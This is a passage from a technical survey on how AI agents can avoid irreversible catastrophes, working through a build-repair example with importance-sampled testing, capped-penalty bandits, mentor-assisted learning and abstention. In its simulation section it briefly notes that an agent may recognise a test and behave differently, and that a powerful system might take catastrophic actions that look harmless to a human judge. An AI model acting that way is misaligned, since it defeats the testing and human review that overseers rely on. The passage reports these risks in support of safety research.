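Suppose the agent has a quick repair method that overwrites the customer database whenever a build contains a certain kind of database script, which happens in one build in 10,000. The company does not know this, but it suspects all builds that involve the database, which make up one build in 1,000. If it simulates only those, one in ten contains the dangerous script, so a is 10.

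The simulation contains 1,000 times as many database builds as real use does. To correct for this, each catastrophe counts as only 1/1,000 of a catastrophe, so the estimated risk is 1/10 × 1/1,000, which is the true rate of one in 10,000. Statisticians call this technique importance sampling, and the correction factor p(x)/g_i(x) is the importance weight.

Importance sampling makes the dangerous builds common, but each one can still produce a very large penalty. The learner therefore also caps the penalty, and its payoff for one trial becomes

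S_i = R(x, i) − min( a(b + ε), p(x′) C(x′, i) / (g_i(x′) τ) )

where x is an ordinary input and x′ an input drawn from the guess. This payoff lies between −a(b + ε) and b, so the number of trials is of order

K (b + a(b + ε))² ln(1/δ) / ε²

and no longer depends on τ. The next table compares the two formulas for two arms with b = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, ignoring constant factors.

| Risk tolerance τ | Trials, standard method | Trials, capped penalty, a = 10 | Trials, capped penalty, a = 100 |
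|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 600 million | 86,000 | 7.4 million |
| 1 in a million | 600 trillion | 86,000 | 7.4 million |
| 1 in a billion | 6 × 10²⁰ | 86,000 | 7.4 million |

### Why the cap does not hide a dangerous arm

With τ at one in a million, the quick method's average penalty is 100, far more than the maximum reward of 1. In the simulation, each dangerous build should give a penalty of 1,000, but the cap reduces this to 10 × 1.1 = 11. A tenth of the simulated builds are dangerous, so the average penalty falls to 1.1, and the quick method's average payoff is still at most 1 − 1.1 = −0.1.

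The model assumes that some arm never causes a catastrophe. This arm has an average payoff of at least zero, so the quick method still looks at least 0.1 worse. The general proof works the same way. Because the guess contains a grain of truth, a dangerous arm's average penalty remains at least b + ε after capping, unless its true penalty was already lower. An arm within ε of the best must have an average penalty below b + ε, so the cap never affected it and its measured payoff is accurate.

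The chosen arm can still have a risk of up to (b + ε)τ per step. If τ is one in a million, that allows up to 1.1 expected catastrophes in a million builds. The company should therefore set τ far below one divided by the number of builds it expects. If τ is one in a billion, the expected number is at most about 0.001, and the formula requires no additional trials.

### Testing one arm repeatedly

In the comments on *Online Learning 2*, Christiano asked whether such a complicated model was necessary. The result seemed to him similar to drawing inputs from the guess and testing an arm on them repeatedly until it failed or looked safe. The number of trials this test needs is proportional to a, whereas in Taylor's model it grows with a². He suggested using the simplest algorithm that shows the effect.

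In the example, the quick method fails on one simulated build in ten, so about 30 builds without a failure would rule out, with 95% confidence, a method that fails this often. With a = 100, the test would need about 300 builds. The corresponding numbers in the table are 86,000 and 7.4 million, although these also cover the comparison of rewards.

Taylor replied that the a² was almost certainly unnecessary and that she and her collaborators had not tried hard to reduce it. A good arm has a low average risk, which should make its estimates less noisy than the proof assumes. She also explained that her model does more than test for safety, because it allows a specific trade-off between reward and catastrophes, while the simple test rejects any arm that ever fails. She agreed that her method amounts to sampling from the guess if the tolerance is zero.

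The difference matters when every useful method has a tiny risk and the only perfectly safe method does nothing. In that case, the simple test would eventually leave the company with an agent that repairs no builds.

### Deciding when to simulate

A fixed exploration phase doesn't suit an agent whose work keeps changing. In a later model, also based on Taylor's idea, an opponent therefore chooses every arm's reward and risk at each step, after seeing how likely the learner is to play each arm. One arm must still be risk-free throughout.

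At each step the learner either explores or deploys. When it explores, it sees the reward and risk of its chosen arm but receives no payoff. When it deploys, it receives the payoff without seeing it. For the repair agent, exploring could mean trying a repair in the test environment and leaving the real build for someone else to fix.

The learner again uses a capped payoff,

S_t(i) = R_t(i) − min( C_t(i) / τ, z )

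where rewards lie between 0 and 1 and z is the largest penalty it takes into account. The probability that it should explore before using arm i is

min( C_t(i) / (zτ), 1 )

If the penalty C/τ is at or above the cap, this probability is 1, so the learner does not deploy the arm on that step. If the penalty is below the cap, the cap has no effect. The capped payoff therefore equals the real one on every step where the learner might deploy the arm.

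The learner does not know the risk exactly, so it uses an estimate that must never be too low. The estimates may be too high, but their total over the run can be at most H times the ideal total, where H is a constant. The learner also explores at a minimum rate γ, even when an arm looks harmless. The next table shows the result with accurate estimates, for τ = one in a million, z = 10 and γ = 0.1.

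| Risk on this build | Full penalty | Capped penalty | Chance of exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| 5 in a million | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 10 | 100% |

Since the learner observes payoffs only when it explores, it divides each observed payoff by the probability of exploring and records zero for deployment steps. If that probability is 10%, for example, it multiplies the payoff by ten. This weighting makes the estimates correct on average. The learner passes them to Exp3, an algorithm for payoffs chosen by an opponent. Exp3 picks arms at random, favouring those with a high estimated total payoff.

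With γ = T^(−1/6) and z = T^(1/6), both the regret and the number of exploration steps are of order T^(5/6) with high probability, whatever the value of τ. The regret includes the reward lost on exploration steps. Ignoring constants, T^(5/6) is 100,000 for a million steps and 10 billion for a trillion, so the average regret per step falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

The constants are large, however. With two arms, δ = 0.05 and H = 1, the proven upper bound on regret over a million steps is more than a million, so an agent that earned nothing would still meet it. After a trillion steps, the bound is still about a tenth of the number of steps. The proof is deliberately loose, and results for similar games suggest that a rate near T^(2/3) might be possible.

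The risk tolerance τ still affects how accurately the learner has to recognise danger in advance. If the company lowers τ to one in a billion, the learner must always explore before using a method with a risk of one in 100 million. If its estimate misses such a risk, the guarantee no longer holds.

### Learning where the failures are

Neither bandit model explains where a good guess comes from. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) learned one from earlier, weaker versions of their agents, which had failed often during training, because the final agents failed too rarely to provide enough examples. The researchers trained a neural network on these failures to predict how likely an agent was to fail from a given starting point, then used its predictions to choose the tests.

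They tried this on a simulated racing car, where failure meant hitting a wall, and a simulated humanoid, where failure meant falling over. The next table gives the median number of test episodes needed to find one failure, and the number needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence.

| Task | To find one failure, random tests | With predictor | To estimate the rate, random tests | With predictor |
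|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The predictor helps much more with finding a failure than with estimating how often failures happen, because a search can stop at the first dangerous start, while an estimate has to cover every kind of failure. Uesato and colleagues showed that the best way to estimate the failure rate is to sample each start in proportion to its usual frequency multiplied by the square root of its failure probability. If two starts are equally common but one fails 100 times as often, it is sampled only ten times as often.

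They also used the method to choose the most reliable of 50 humanoid agents. After 500,000 random test episodes, 36 of the agents had never failed, so random testing could not show which of them was most reliable. The guided tests quickly exposed the weaker agents, and the agent chosen with them was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen with random tests.

The approach depends on strong agents failing in ways related to how weak ones fail. A simpler method, which repeated the starting conditions that had caused failures during training, found no failures for one humanoid agent, although random tests showed that the agent could still fall. A predictor trained on old failures may also miss a new agent's failures if they are of an entirely new kind.

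### Rare failures in language models

A catastrophe may also result from the agent's own random choices rather than from the input. A language model writes by repeatedly drawing the next piece of text at random, so the same request can lead to a safe action a billion times and a harmful one once. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate how often the harmful action occurs by changing the model's weights so that it fails more often. They then correct each result for how much more likely the altered model was to produce it than the original.

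Suppose that the altered model fails in a share r of its outputs. For N outputs, the variance of the estimate, relative to the square of the true failure rate, is

(1 − r + D) / (r × N)

where D measures how unevenly the change has increased the different routes to failure. If the altered model fails half the time and all routes have become more likely by the same factor, D is zero, and 128 outputs give a typical error of about 9%, however rare the original failure is. If D is 10, the typical error is about 40%.

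Yang and colleagues tested their method on two fairly small models, using more than 300 events with true probabilities as low as one in a billion. For one group of events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, with training included. With 128 outputs from the smaller model, 95% of repeated estimates for events less likely than one in ten million were, on average, within a factor of about 16 of the truth. That is precise enough to distinguish one in a billion from one in a million, but not to set a tight limit.

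The most worrying error is missing a route to failure. If 90% of a model's failures follow a route that the altered model almost never takes, nearly every batch of outputs will give an estimate ten times too low. The batch will also look consistent, because it lacks the outputs that would reveal the problem. The condition that a guess contains a grain of truth rules out this case, but nobody can confirm it from the sampled outputs alone.

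It is therefore safer to guess too broadly than too narrowly. To study an agent that gains special permissions and then deletes data, Yang and colleagues suggest making delete commands in general more likely. Many of the outputs will be harmless because the agent lacks the permissions, but this only wastes samples. A search limited to one way of gaining permissions might miss most of the failures.

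Another safeguard is to draw some tests from the guess and the rest from ordinary inputs. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses such a mixture to limit the importance weights, and *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) does the same for a robot that fails only about once in 2,800 ordinary runs. If half of the tests use ordinary inputs, no weight can exceed 2, so a single unexpected failure cannot distort the estimate too much. But if the guess misses a type of failure, only the ordinary half can find it, and it appears there at its natural rate. If that rate is one in 100,000, finding the failure takes about 200,000 tests on average.

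### What the simulation has to get right

*Online Learning 2* acknowledges that it may be very hard to find a guess that satisfies the grain of truth condition for every arm and every input. The learner also has to know how common each input is in real use, because this determines the importance weights. If dangerous database builds become ten times more common after the company changes its products, the true risk of the quick method will be ten times the estimate.

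There must also be an arm that never causes a catastrophe. A reader of *Learning with catastrophes* pointed out that this is impossible if the oracle judges only outcomes and the environment can do anything, because some environments produce a disaster whatever the agent does. Christiano's oracle avoids this problem by marking a transcript as catastrophic only if the agent made a terrible decision in a plausible situation. The company may therefore still lose its database even when the agent is blameless.

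The simulation also has to reveal the risk. In Taylor's model, the learner sees the risk on each input as a number. If the quick method instead damaged the database at random on one build in 10,000 of every kind, no build would be identifiable in advance as more dangerous than the rest. A test environment that showed only whether the damage had happened would then need thousands of trials to reveal the risk. To find it in fewer trials, the company would have to influence the random events themselves, as Yang and colleagues do with the model's outputs.

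Other risks may never appear in simulated builds. The test environment may lack the password that lets the agent reach the real database, or the agent may recognise the test and behave differently. Simulation also helps only if someone recognises the harm. Christiano notes that a powerful AI system might take catastrophic actions that look harmless to a human judge, and suggests that people and AI systems judge together, as a team more capable than the system they are training.

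Finally, the agent's actions in the simulation must not affect the outside world, but in some tests of language-model agents they already have. Deliberately choosing dangerous inputs makes such a failure more harmful. In ordinary use, the quick method would overwrite the real database once in 10,000 builds. In a test that used dangerous inputs and was accidentally connected to that database, it would do so about once in ten builds.

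## Asking for help or abstaining when a failure cannot be undone

Simulation cannot prepare an agent for every dangerous build, so the agent will meet some for the first time in real use. If a wrong repair might destroy the company's only customer database, the agent cannot safely learn which repair is right by trial and error. It can ask someone who knows, or leave the build alone.

### Why a low average risk is not enough

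Suppose an agent gets more careful as it learns, so that its risk of a catastrophe at step t is 1/(2√t). The risk is 5% at step 100 and 0.5% at step 10,000. The average risk over the first 10,000 steps is about 1%, and it keeps falling towards zero as the run continues. If each catastrophe only reduced the total reward by one unit, this agent would have sublinear regret compared with one that took no risks.

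But the risks add up to about 99. The company could absorb 99 failures in a low-stakes setting, but here the first one ends the run, so the agent survives only if it avoids a catastrophe at every step. The chance of this is the product of all the factors 1 − 1/(2√t), or about 2 in 10⁴⁴.

The agent needs subconstant regret, which means the total loss, not just the average, goes to zero as runs get longer. Although risk can only accumulate during a run, the agent can achieve this if it knows the length of the run, T, and acts more cautiously in longer runs. With a risk of T^(−1.5) at each step, for example, the total risk is at most 1% in a run of 10,000 steps and 0.1% in a run of a million.

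### The Heaven or Hell problem

An agent that starts with no knowledge cannot achieve this by trial and error. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two actions, a and b. The agent earns 1 per step as long as it chooses a. If it ever chooses b, it enters a trap, a state in which it earns 0 forever. A second environment is the same but with a and b swapped.

Before its first action, the agent has no evidence about which of the two environments it is in, and each action leads to the trap in one of them. Any agent therefore loses about 500,000 over a million steps, averaged across the two environments, so its regret grows linearly in at least one of them.

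An agent that avoids an untried action might miss out on permanently high reward, but trying the action might bring disaster. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the Heaven or Hell problem.

Most proofs in reinforcement learning avoid the problem by assumption. Some assume that the agent can always return to any earlier state, and others that something resets it after every episode. Many also compare the agent with the best policy only from the agent's current state onwards. An agent in Hell then has no regret, because nothing it could do would help. Kosoy points out that algorithms with low regret in this sense eventually enter every trap they encounter.

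### Maximising the chance of survival

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) solves the problem by giving the agent a mentor. At each step the agent sees an input, such as a description of a failed build, and either chooses an action itself or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do.

The payoff μ_t is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at step t, provided that none has happened before. If a repair has a one in 1,000 chance of destroying the database, its payoff is 0.999. The agent tries to maximise the product

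μ_1 × μ_2 × … × μ_T

which is its chance of getting through the whole run. Its regret is the mentor's product minus its own. If an engineer would have kept the database safe with a probability of 98% and the agent does so with a probability of 95%, the regret is 0.03.

The agent never observes its payoffs, because in practice it can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. All its information comes from the mentor, but it must also become self-sufficient, so the share of steps on which it asks for help must go to zero as the number of steps, T, grows.

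To learn from the mentor's answers, the agent has to apply them to other builds. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume what they call local generalization. If m(x) is the mentor's action for input x, then for any two inputs x and x′

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

where L is a constant. In other words, copying what the mentor did on a similar build is almost as safe as asking again. If L is 0.01 and the two builds are 0.1 apart, copying adds at most 0.001 to the risk.

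### Why occasional questions can fail

Plaut and colleagues proved that even under these assumptions, the worst-case regret approaches 1, the highest possible value, if the number of questions grows more slowly than T. In that worst case, the agent would almost certainly not survive, although the mentor certainly would.

The proof describes each build by a number between 0 and 1 and divides this interval into many equal sections. One of two repair methods is safe throughout each section. The other is safe at the edges of the section, but its risk rises towards the middle as fast as L allows. Since both methods are safe at the edges, knowing which method is safe throughout one section doesn't help predict which is safe throughout the next.

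Suppose L is 1, there are 10,000 sections, and the agent asks 1,000 questions during a million builds. It learns the safe method in at most 1,000 sections and guesses in the other 9,000. On average, half of those guesses are wrong, so it uses the wrong method on about 450,000 builds. Each of these carries an average risk of one in 40,000, but the risks add up to 11.25, which leaves the agent with about a one in 77,000 chance of survival.

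The number of sections must be between the number of questions and the number of builds. With a million sections, a wrong choice would carry a risk of at most one in two million, so even an agent that was always wrong would have at least about a 61% chance of surviving.

In the version published in 2025, Plaut and colleagues write that an algorithm either keeps asking for help on a constant share of steps or is "nearly guaranteed to cause catastrophe".

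### Asking about unfamiliar cases

The impossibility proof relies on a mentor whose choices follow no simple pattern. If the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn, the agent can combine an ordinary learning algorithm with a check for unfamiliar inputs.

The learning part is a standard algorithm called Hedge, which keeps a weight for each policy the mentor might be following. On each build, the agent does the following:

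1. With a small probability p, it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of the policies that would have chosen differently.
2. Otherwise, it draws a policy at random, favouring those with high weights, and finds out which repair method that policy would use.
3. It looks through its records for the most similar build on which the mentor chose the same method. If even that build is too different, it asks the mentor and adds the new build to its records.
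4. If the recorded build is similar enough, it uses the method without asking.

The third step uses only builds on which the mentor chose the proposed method, because a very similar build would be no reassurance if the mentor had used a different method on it.

Hedge limits the number of mistakes, which are builds where the agent's choice differs from the mentor's, and the similarity check limits the harm from each mistake. When the agent wrongly chooses the quick repair, the mentor must have chosen that repair on an almost identical build, so by local generalization the additional risk is small.

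The agent sets a precision ε, which determines both limits. If n numbers describe each input, it treats an input as unfamiliar when the distance exceeds ε^(1/n), and it asks at random with probability 1/√(εT). With the best choice of ε, Plaut and colleagues prove that

regret is at most of order T^(−1/(2n+1))

questions are at most of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2))

apart from logarithmic factors. For a million builds described by one number, ε is 0.0001, so the agent asks at random on 10% of builds. Ignoring constants and logarithms, its regret is about 0.01 and it asks about 100,000 questions. For a trillion builds, regret falls to 0.0001 and the share of builds with a question to 1%. The missing factors are not negligible, however, since ln T alone is 13.8 for a million builds.

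### Which mentors an agent can learn from

The guarantee holds under either of two conditions, which are also the usual ones for online learning without catastrophes.

One condition is that the class of possible mentor policies has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes that an opponent who chooses the inputs can force on the best possible learner. Even very simple classes can have infinite dimension. Suppose the engineer uses the quick repair on every build below a certain size, but the agent doesn't know that size. An opponent can keep presenting builds from the middle of the range still in doubt and force mistakes forever.

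The other condition is a finite VC dimension and smooth inputs. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which the policies in the class can produce every possible combination of two actions. For the size threshold it is 1, because no policy in the class uses the quick repair on only the larger of two builds. Inputs are smooth if, for some fixed σ, no group of them is more than 1/σ times as likely as under a uniform distribution. An opponent then can't keep choosing builds right at the threshold. Plaut and colleagues leave open whether a finite VC dimension is enough when the opponent fully controls the inputs.

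Local generalization is also necessary. Without it, any departure from the mentor's choice could be fatal, so the agent would have to make no mistakes. Plaut and colleagues prove that avoiding all mistakes is impossible in general, even with smooth inputs and a finite VC dimension.

The algorithm can also be impractical to run because it first replaces the policy class with a finite list, which can contain up to (41/ε)^d policies for a class of VC dimension d. With d = 10 and ε = 0.0001, that limit is about 10⁵⁶.

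### Irreversible environments without resets

The 2024 model covers only survival. An agent could meet its standard by doing nothing useful, if the mentor did the same. The model also treats the sequence of inputs as fixed, whereas a real repair affects which problems come up next.

The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues considers Markov decision processes in which some actions are irreversible and nobody resets the agent. It defines regret by comparing two runs from the same starting state, one by the mentor and one by the agent. If the mentor goes to a high-reward state ("Heaven") and the agent goes to a low-reward state ("Hell"), the agent loses almost the full reward on every later step.

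The proof has three parts. The first turns an ordinary learning algorithm, which sees the right answer after every step, into one that sees it only when it asks. The agent asks at random and trains only on those steps. Because these steps are a random sample, its error rate on them matches, on average, its error rate on the other steps. If it makes 20 mistakes on 100,000 sampled builds, it makes about 200 over a million builds.

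In the second part, the agent also checks for unfamiliar inputs, as in the earlier algorithm. With this check, the total chance of catastrophe goes to zero.

The third part shows that the same agent also earns nearly as much as the mentor. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a run that goes wrong loses at most T. If the agent's additional chance of going wrong is R, it loses about R × T on average. When R goes to zero, this loss grows more slowly than T.

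Nobody tells the agent which states are bad. But because it never sees the payoffs, its behaviour doesn't depend on them, so the survival guarantee holds for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization. Plaut and colleagues use this to show that the agent is not much more likely than the mentor to end up in any given set of states.

The resulting bounds on regret and on the number of questions are both of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), again ignoring logarithmic factors. The next table gives the corresponding share of steps on which the agent asks a question, ignoring constants as well. The same percentages apply to the average regret per step.

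| Numbers describing each state | Share of steps with a question, 1 million steps | 1 trillion steps | Steps until the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 0.1% | 100 million |
| 2 | 10% | 1% | 1 trillion |
| 5 | 32% | 10% | 10²⁴ |
| 10 | 53% | 28% | 10⁴⁴ |

The shares rise so quickly because the agent has to ask about every region of the state space, and the number of regions grows exponentially with n. A realistic description of a failed build would need far more than ten numbers. Plaut and colleagues call their bounds "only barely sublinear" when n is large and say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They expect that giving the agent a set of recorded mentor decisions at the start could improve the bounds considerably, because it would no longer have to cover the whole space with its own questions.

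### Bayesian learners with a mentor

Earlier methods used probabilities instead of distances to decide when to ask. Kosoy's agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the environment works and how the mentor (Kosoy's "advisor") behaves. The mentor must never take an action that leads to a trap, and must take the best action with at least some small probability.

At regular intervals, the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the policy that would be best if the hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor might take that action under every hypothesis it still considers possible. If so, the action must be safe, because the mentor takes only safe actions. If not, the agent lets the mentor act and updates its beliefs. It permanently discards hypotheses whose probability becomes very low.

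In the example with actions a and b, the agent needs to ask the mentor only once. When the mentor chooses a, the agent can rule out the environment in which a leads to the trap.

Kosoy's agent can also do better than its mentor. For example, a mentor who is an engineer and picks at random among several safe repair methods would earn only an average reward, but the agent would learn which methods are safe and could then work out which is best. The algorithms by Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that the agent does nearly as well as the mentor.

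Ignoring constants, Kosoy's bounds limit regret to about 32,000 and the number of questions to only about 32 for a planning horizon of a million steps. But the constants grow at least as fast as N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses they are at least 1,000 times as large, and the regret bound exceeds a million. The proof also requires a finite number of states, so given enough time the agent could ask about every state.

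*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows an infinite list of possible world models and lets the environment depend on everything that has happened so far. The agent takes the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95%. It then chooses the policy whose lowest expected reward across these models is highest.

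Suppose the agent gives three models probabilities of 60%, 32% and 8%. A new repair method would earn 0.9 in the first two models and 0 in the third, while the usual method earns 0.5 in all of them. The new method has the higher average, 0.83, but when β is 95% the agent has to include the third model, so it keeps the usual method. If later evidence reduces the third model's probability to 4%, the other two cover 96% and the agent switches to the new method. If β were 99%, it would still keep the usual one.

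A pessimistic agent avoids anything new, so it would learn very little by itself. At each step, it therefore samples one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its beliefs and uses them to calculate how well the mentor would do. If that value exceeds the agent's worst-case estimate of how well it would do itself by more than a random positive amount, the mentor acts instead.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of the agent asking its mentor for help goes to zero and that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor. Plaut and colleagues note that this comparison starts from whatever state the agent has reached, so it would not by itself rule out an early catastrophe.

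A separate safety theorem shows that, for any event in a broad class, the operator can set β high enough that the agent will probably never be the first to cause it. Nobody has to define the event in the agent's program. For example, if nobody has ever deleted the customer database, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not be the first to do so. But the theorem no longer applies once the event has happened, even if the mentor caused it.

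The proof requires the agent's list of models to include the true environment. This is easy to satisfy with a large enough list, but the agent's beliefs are then generally too hard to compute. Cohen and Hutter describe their agent as idealised and hope that practical approximations will keep its properties.

### Learning without a mentor

In 2025, Plaut and colleagues listed learning without a mentor as future work. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies an agent that cannot ask for help but can abstain. On each input, the agent either abstains and receives a reward of 0, or commits, which means using a policy it already has. The expected reward from committing is at most 1 and can be arbitrarily negative.

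The existing policy works well on familiar inputs. The model represents the most familiar input as the origin of a space, so an input's distance from the origin measures how unusual it is. The expected reward from committing is positive at the origin and changes by at most L per unit of distance. The agent sees this reward only when it commits, and with random noise.

Unlike most safe-baseline methods, this approach needs neither known slack nor a limit on the harm from one trial, but the harm must increase gradually as inputs become less familiar.

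Two short proofs show when caution is necessary and when it cannot help. In the first, committing at distance d brings a reward of 1 − L × d, and extreme inputs are common enough that the average distance is infinite, as in the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. Inputs at a distance between 100 and 1,000 are about a tenth as common as those between 10 and 100, but committing on them loses about ten times as much. Each tenfold range therefore adds about the same amount to the expected loss. There are infinitely many such ranges, so the expected loss from one blind commitment is infinite.

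UCB1 starts by trying every arm once, so its expected regret here is infinite after a single commitment. Abstaining on the first 100 inputs and then committing blindly would not help, because input 101 comes from the same distribution.

In the second proof, every input lies at distance T, the number of steps in the run. Committing always earns 1 in a good world and 1 − L × T in a bad one, and the agent cannot tell which world it is in until it first commits. An agent that ever commits loses L × T − 1 in the bad world, while one that never commits misses a reward of 1 on every step in the good world. With L = 1 and 10,000 steps, the average loss over the two worlds is about 5,000 either way, so no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret.

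This is the Heaven or Hell problem with a safe option added. The agent can avoid disaster by taking that option, but it still cannot find out what reward it is missing.

### The trusted region

Liaw and Plaut's algorithm experiments only where a mistake would be affordable. It draws a trusted region around the origin with a radius of ln T and divides the region into small cubes with sides of length T^(−1/(n+2)). For each input, it does the following:

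1. If the input lies outside the region, it abstains.
2. If the input lies inside, it takes the average reward from earlier commitments in the same cube and adds a margin for noise and for differences within the cube.
3. If the total is below zero, committing in this cube is almost certainly harmful, so it abstains there from now on.
4. Otherwise it commits and records the reward.

For a million steps with one-dimensional inputs and L = 1, the radius is 13.8 and there are about 2,800 cubes. The expected loss from any commitment is at most about 14, however extreme the inputs are.

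Inside the region, the agent is as optimistic as a UCB algorithm, because it commits until the evidence shows harm. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the rule is applied to exact averages, the agent needs two trials to rule out a cube with an average reward of −10, but more than 450 to rule out one with an average of −0.5. The proof also assumes that the noise has light tails, which excludes a repair that works on almost every familiar build but randomly destroys the database on one in a million.

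The expected regret is at most of order

(L + σ²) × T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × P(distance ≥ ln T)

where σ describes the size of the noise. The first term is the cost of learning inside the region and the second is the reward missed by abstaining outside it. For any fixed distribution of inputs, both grow more slowly than T.

They can still be very large. With n = 1, L = σ = 1 and other constants ignored, the first term is about 3.8 million for a million steps, although an agent that always abstained would lose at most a million. For a trillion steps, it is about 15% of T. With Cauchy inputs, 4.6% lie outside the region in a run of a million steps, and the share falls below 1% only in runs of more than 10²⁷ steps. An operator who knows the distribution of inputs can improve this by choosing a different radius.

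Liaw and Plaut ran simulations of up to 500,000 steps with two kinds of input and two reward functions. They compared their algorithm with always committing, always abstaining, and Lipschitz UCB1, which divides the inputs into cubes and explores all of them. They repeated each simulation ten times.

| Reward from committing | Inputs | Always commit | Always abstain | Lipschitz UCB1 | Trusted region |
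|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 everywhere | Gaussian | no regret | very high regret | low | low |
| 1 everywhere | Cauchy | no regret | very high regret | low | low |
| 1 minus the distance | Gaussian | very high regret | steadily growing regret | low | low |
| 1 minus the distance | Cauchy | very high regret | steadily growing regret | very high | low |

Caution made a large difference only in the last row, where extreme inputs were common and led to large losses. Among 500,000 Cauchy inputs, the most extreme one typically lies several hundred thousand units from the origin. Committing once on such an input loses more than the total of about 140,000 that a perfect agent would earn in the whole run.

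The simulations used one-dimensional inputs and rewards that matched the theory exactly, so they illustrate the algorithm but do not test it on a realistic task. Liaw and Plaut found no other risk-sensitive algorithm that would allow a fair comparison.

They also acknowledge that no loss in their model is irreparable in every run. A loss of a million ruins a run of a million steps, but an agent that runs for a trillion steps can make up for it. The model has no traps, so it does not fully capture failures such as the permanent loss of a database.

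### The mentor's own risk and workload

The survival guarantee depends on how reliably the mentor avoids disaster. Suppose the company's engineer has a one in 100,000 chance of destroying the database on each build. Over a million builds, the engineer would have only about a 0.005% chance of never destroying it. An agent that was certain to destroy the database would then have almost no regret.

The mentor's risk per build has to be below about one in 100 million to keep the total risk over a million builds below 1%. By the rule of three, establishing this with 95% confidence would take about 300 million builds without a catastrophe, so the company cannot rely on the engineer's record alone. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no almost perfectly safe mentor exists, it may be better not to use AI for the task.

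It is safer for the agent to ask what the mentor would do than to rely on the mentor to object to its plans. Cohen and Hutter warn that a person who watches an agent and intervenes when something looks wrong may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster. But the same person might never carry out such a sequence themselves, simply because it is complicated.

The mentor must also be available whenever the agent asks. When two numbers describe each build, the agent asks about 100,000 questions in a million builds, as the table above shows. An engineer who answered 50 a day would need 2,000 working days to answer them all. Liaw and Plaut expect that providing a human supervisor for each AI system may become impractical as companies deploy more of them.

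### Judging which cases are similar

Both approaches depend on recognising unfamiliar inputs. Plaut and colleagues use the example of a spot on an X-ray. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm usually carry a similar risk of cancer. But if the risk rises sharply above 3 mm, a similarity measure based only on size would wrongly place the two spots close together, and a better measure would place them far apart.

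Software has many such jumps. Two builds may differ by a single line, but if that line deletes a table, a repair harmless on one may destroy data on the other. An agent that compared builds by size and programming language would consider the second build familiar and would not ask for help.

The agent does not have to construct a good measure itself, and the algorithms by Plaut and colleagues do not need to know L. But the algorithms need a detector that always recognises when an input is far from all the relevant recorded ones, which Plaut and colleagues describe as a major open problem. Even a very good detector may not be enough. Suppose it misses one dangerous build in every 100,000 builds, and the agent has an even chance of choosing the wrong repair on each one missed. The agent's chance of getting through a million builds without such a mistake is then about one in 1,000.

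Liaw and Plaut's algorithm needs more information, including L and the size of the noise. If the true L is ten times the assumed one, a commitment at the edge of the trusted region can cause a loss ten times as large as planned. The algorithm also assumes that inputs keep coming from the same distribution, which may not hold if the company changes its products.

### When doing nothing is not safe

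Abstaining protects the agent only if abstaining is itself harmless. Leaving a build broken for a day may do the company very little harm, but not if the build contains an urgent security fix. Timing also matters, because an agent that declines to start a database migration does no damage, while one that stops halfway may leave the data unusable. The agent therefore has to recognise an unfamiliar case before it acts, but some unfamiliar cases look ordinary until the work is under way.

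An agent that abstains also doesn't learn what would have happened if it had acted. Outside the trusted region, Liaw and Plaut's agent would keep abstaining no matter how many inputs it saw, even if its policy worked perfectly there. The company could pass these builds to an engineer and add the engineer's repairs to the agent's records. The agent would in effect be asking for help and getting it later, which would be practical for any build that can wait.

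## How language-model agents explore in practice

Regret bounds apply to an agent that follows a specific rule, such as playing the arm with the highest index. Most current AI agents run on a language model, which takes a prompt containing the task description and the results so far and generates the next choice. This process doesn't compute an exploration bonus unless a developer adds one, so only experiments can show whether such an agent explores enough. Researchers usually test this by describing a bandit problem in the prompt and having the model choose arms.

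### The first tests

In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a problem with five buttons. One button produced a reward 60% of the time and the other four 40% of the time. Most runs lasted 100 steps.

Many runs ended in a suffix failure, meaning that from some step on, the model never pressed the best button. With the most basic prompt, this happened to GPT-4 in more than 60% of its 20 runs, each 500 steps long. In most of the other runs, GPT-4 found the best button early and pressed it almost every time.

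The researchers also varied the prompt by adding a hint to explore, replacing the raw history with each button's number of presses and average reward, asking for step-by-step reasoning, or asking for probabilities instead of a single choice. The next table gives some results for GPT-4 after 100 steps, with ten runs per prompt. Median reward is scaled so that 0 is the expected result of always pressing a worse button and 1 is the expected result of always pressing the best.

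| Prompt or algorithm | Runs that never chose the best button in the second half | Median reward |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 50% | 0.63 |
| Hint only | 70% | 0.45 |
| Summary only | 60% | 0.60 |
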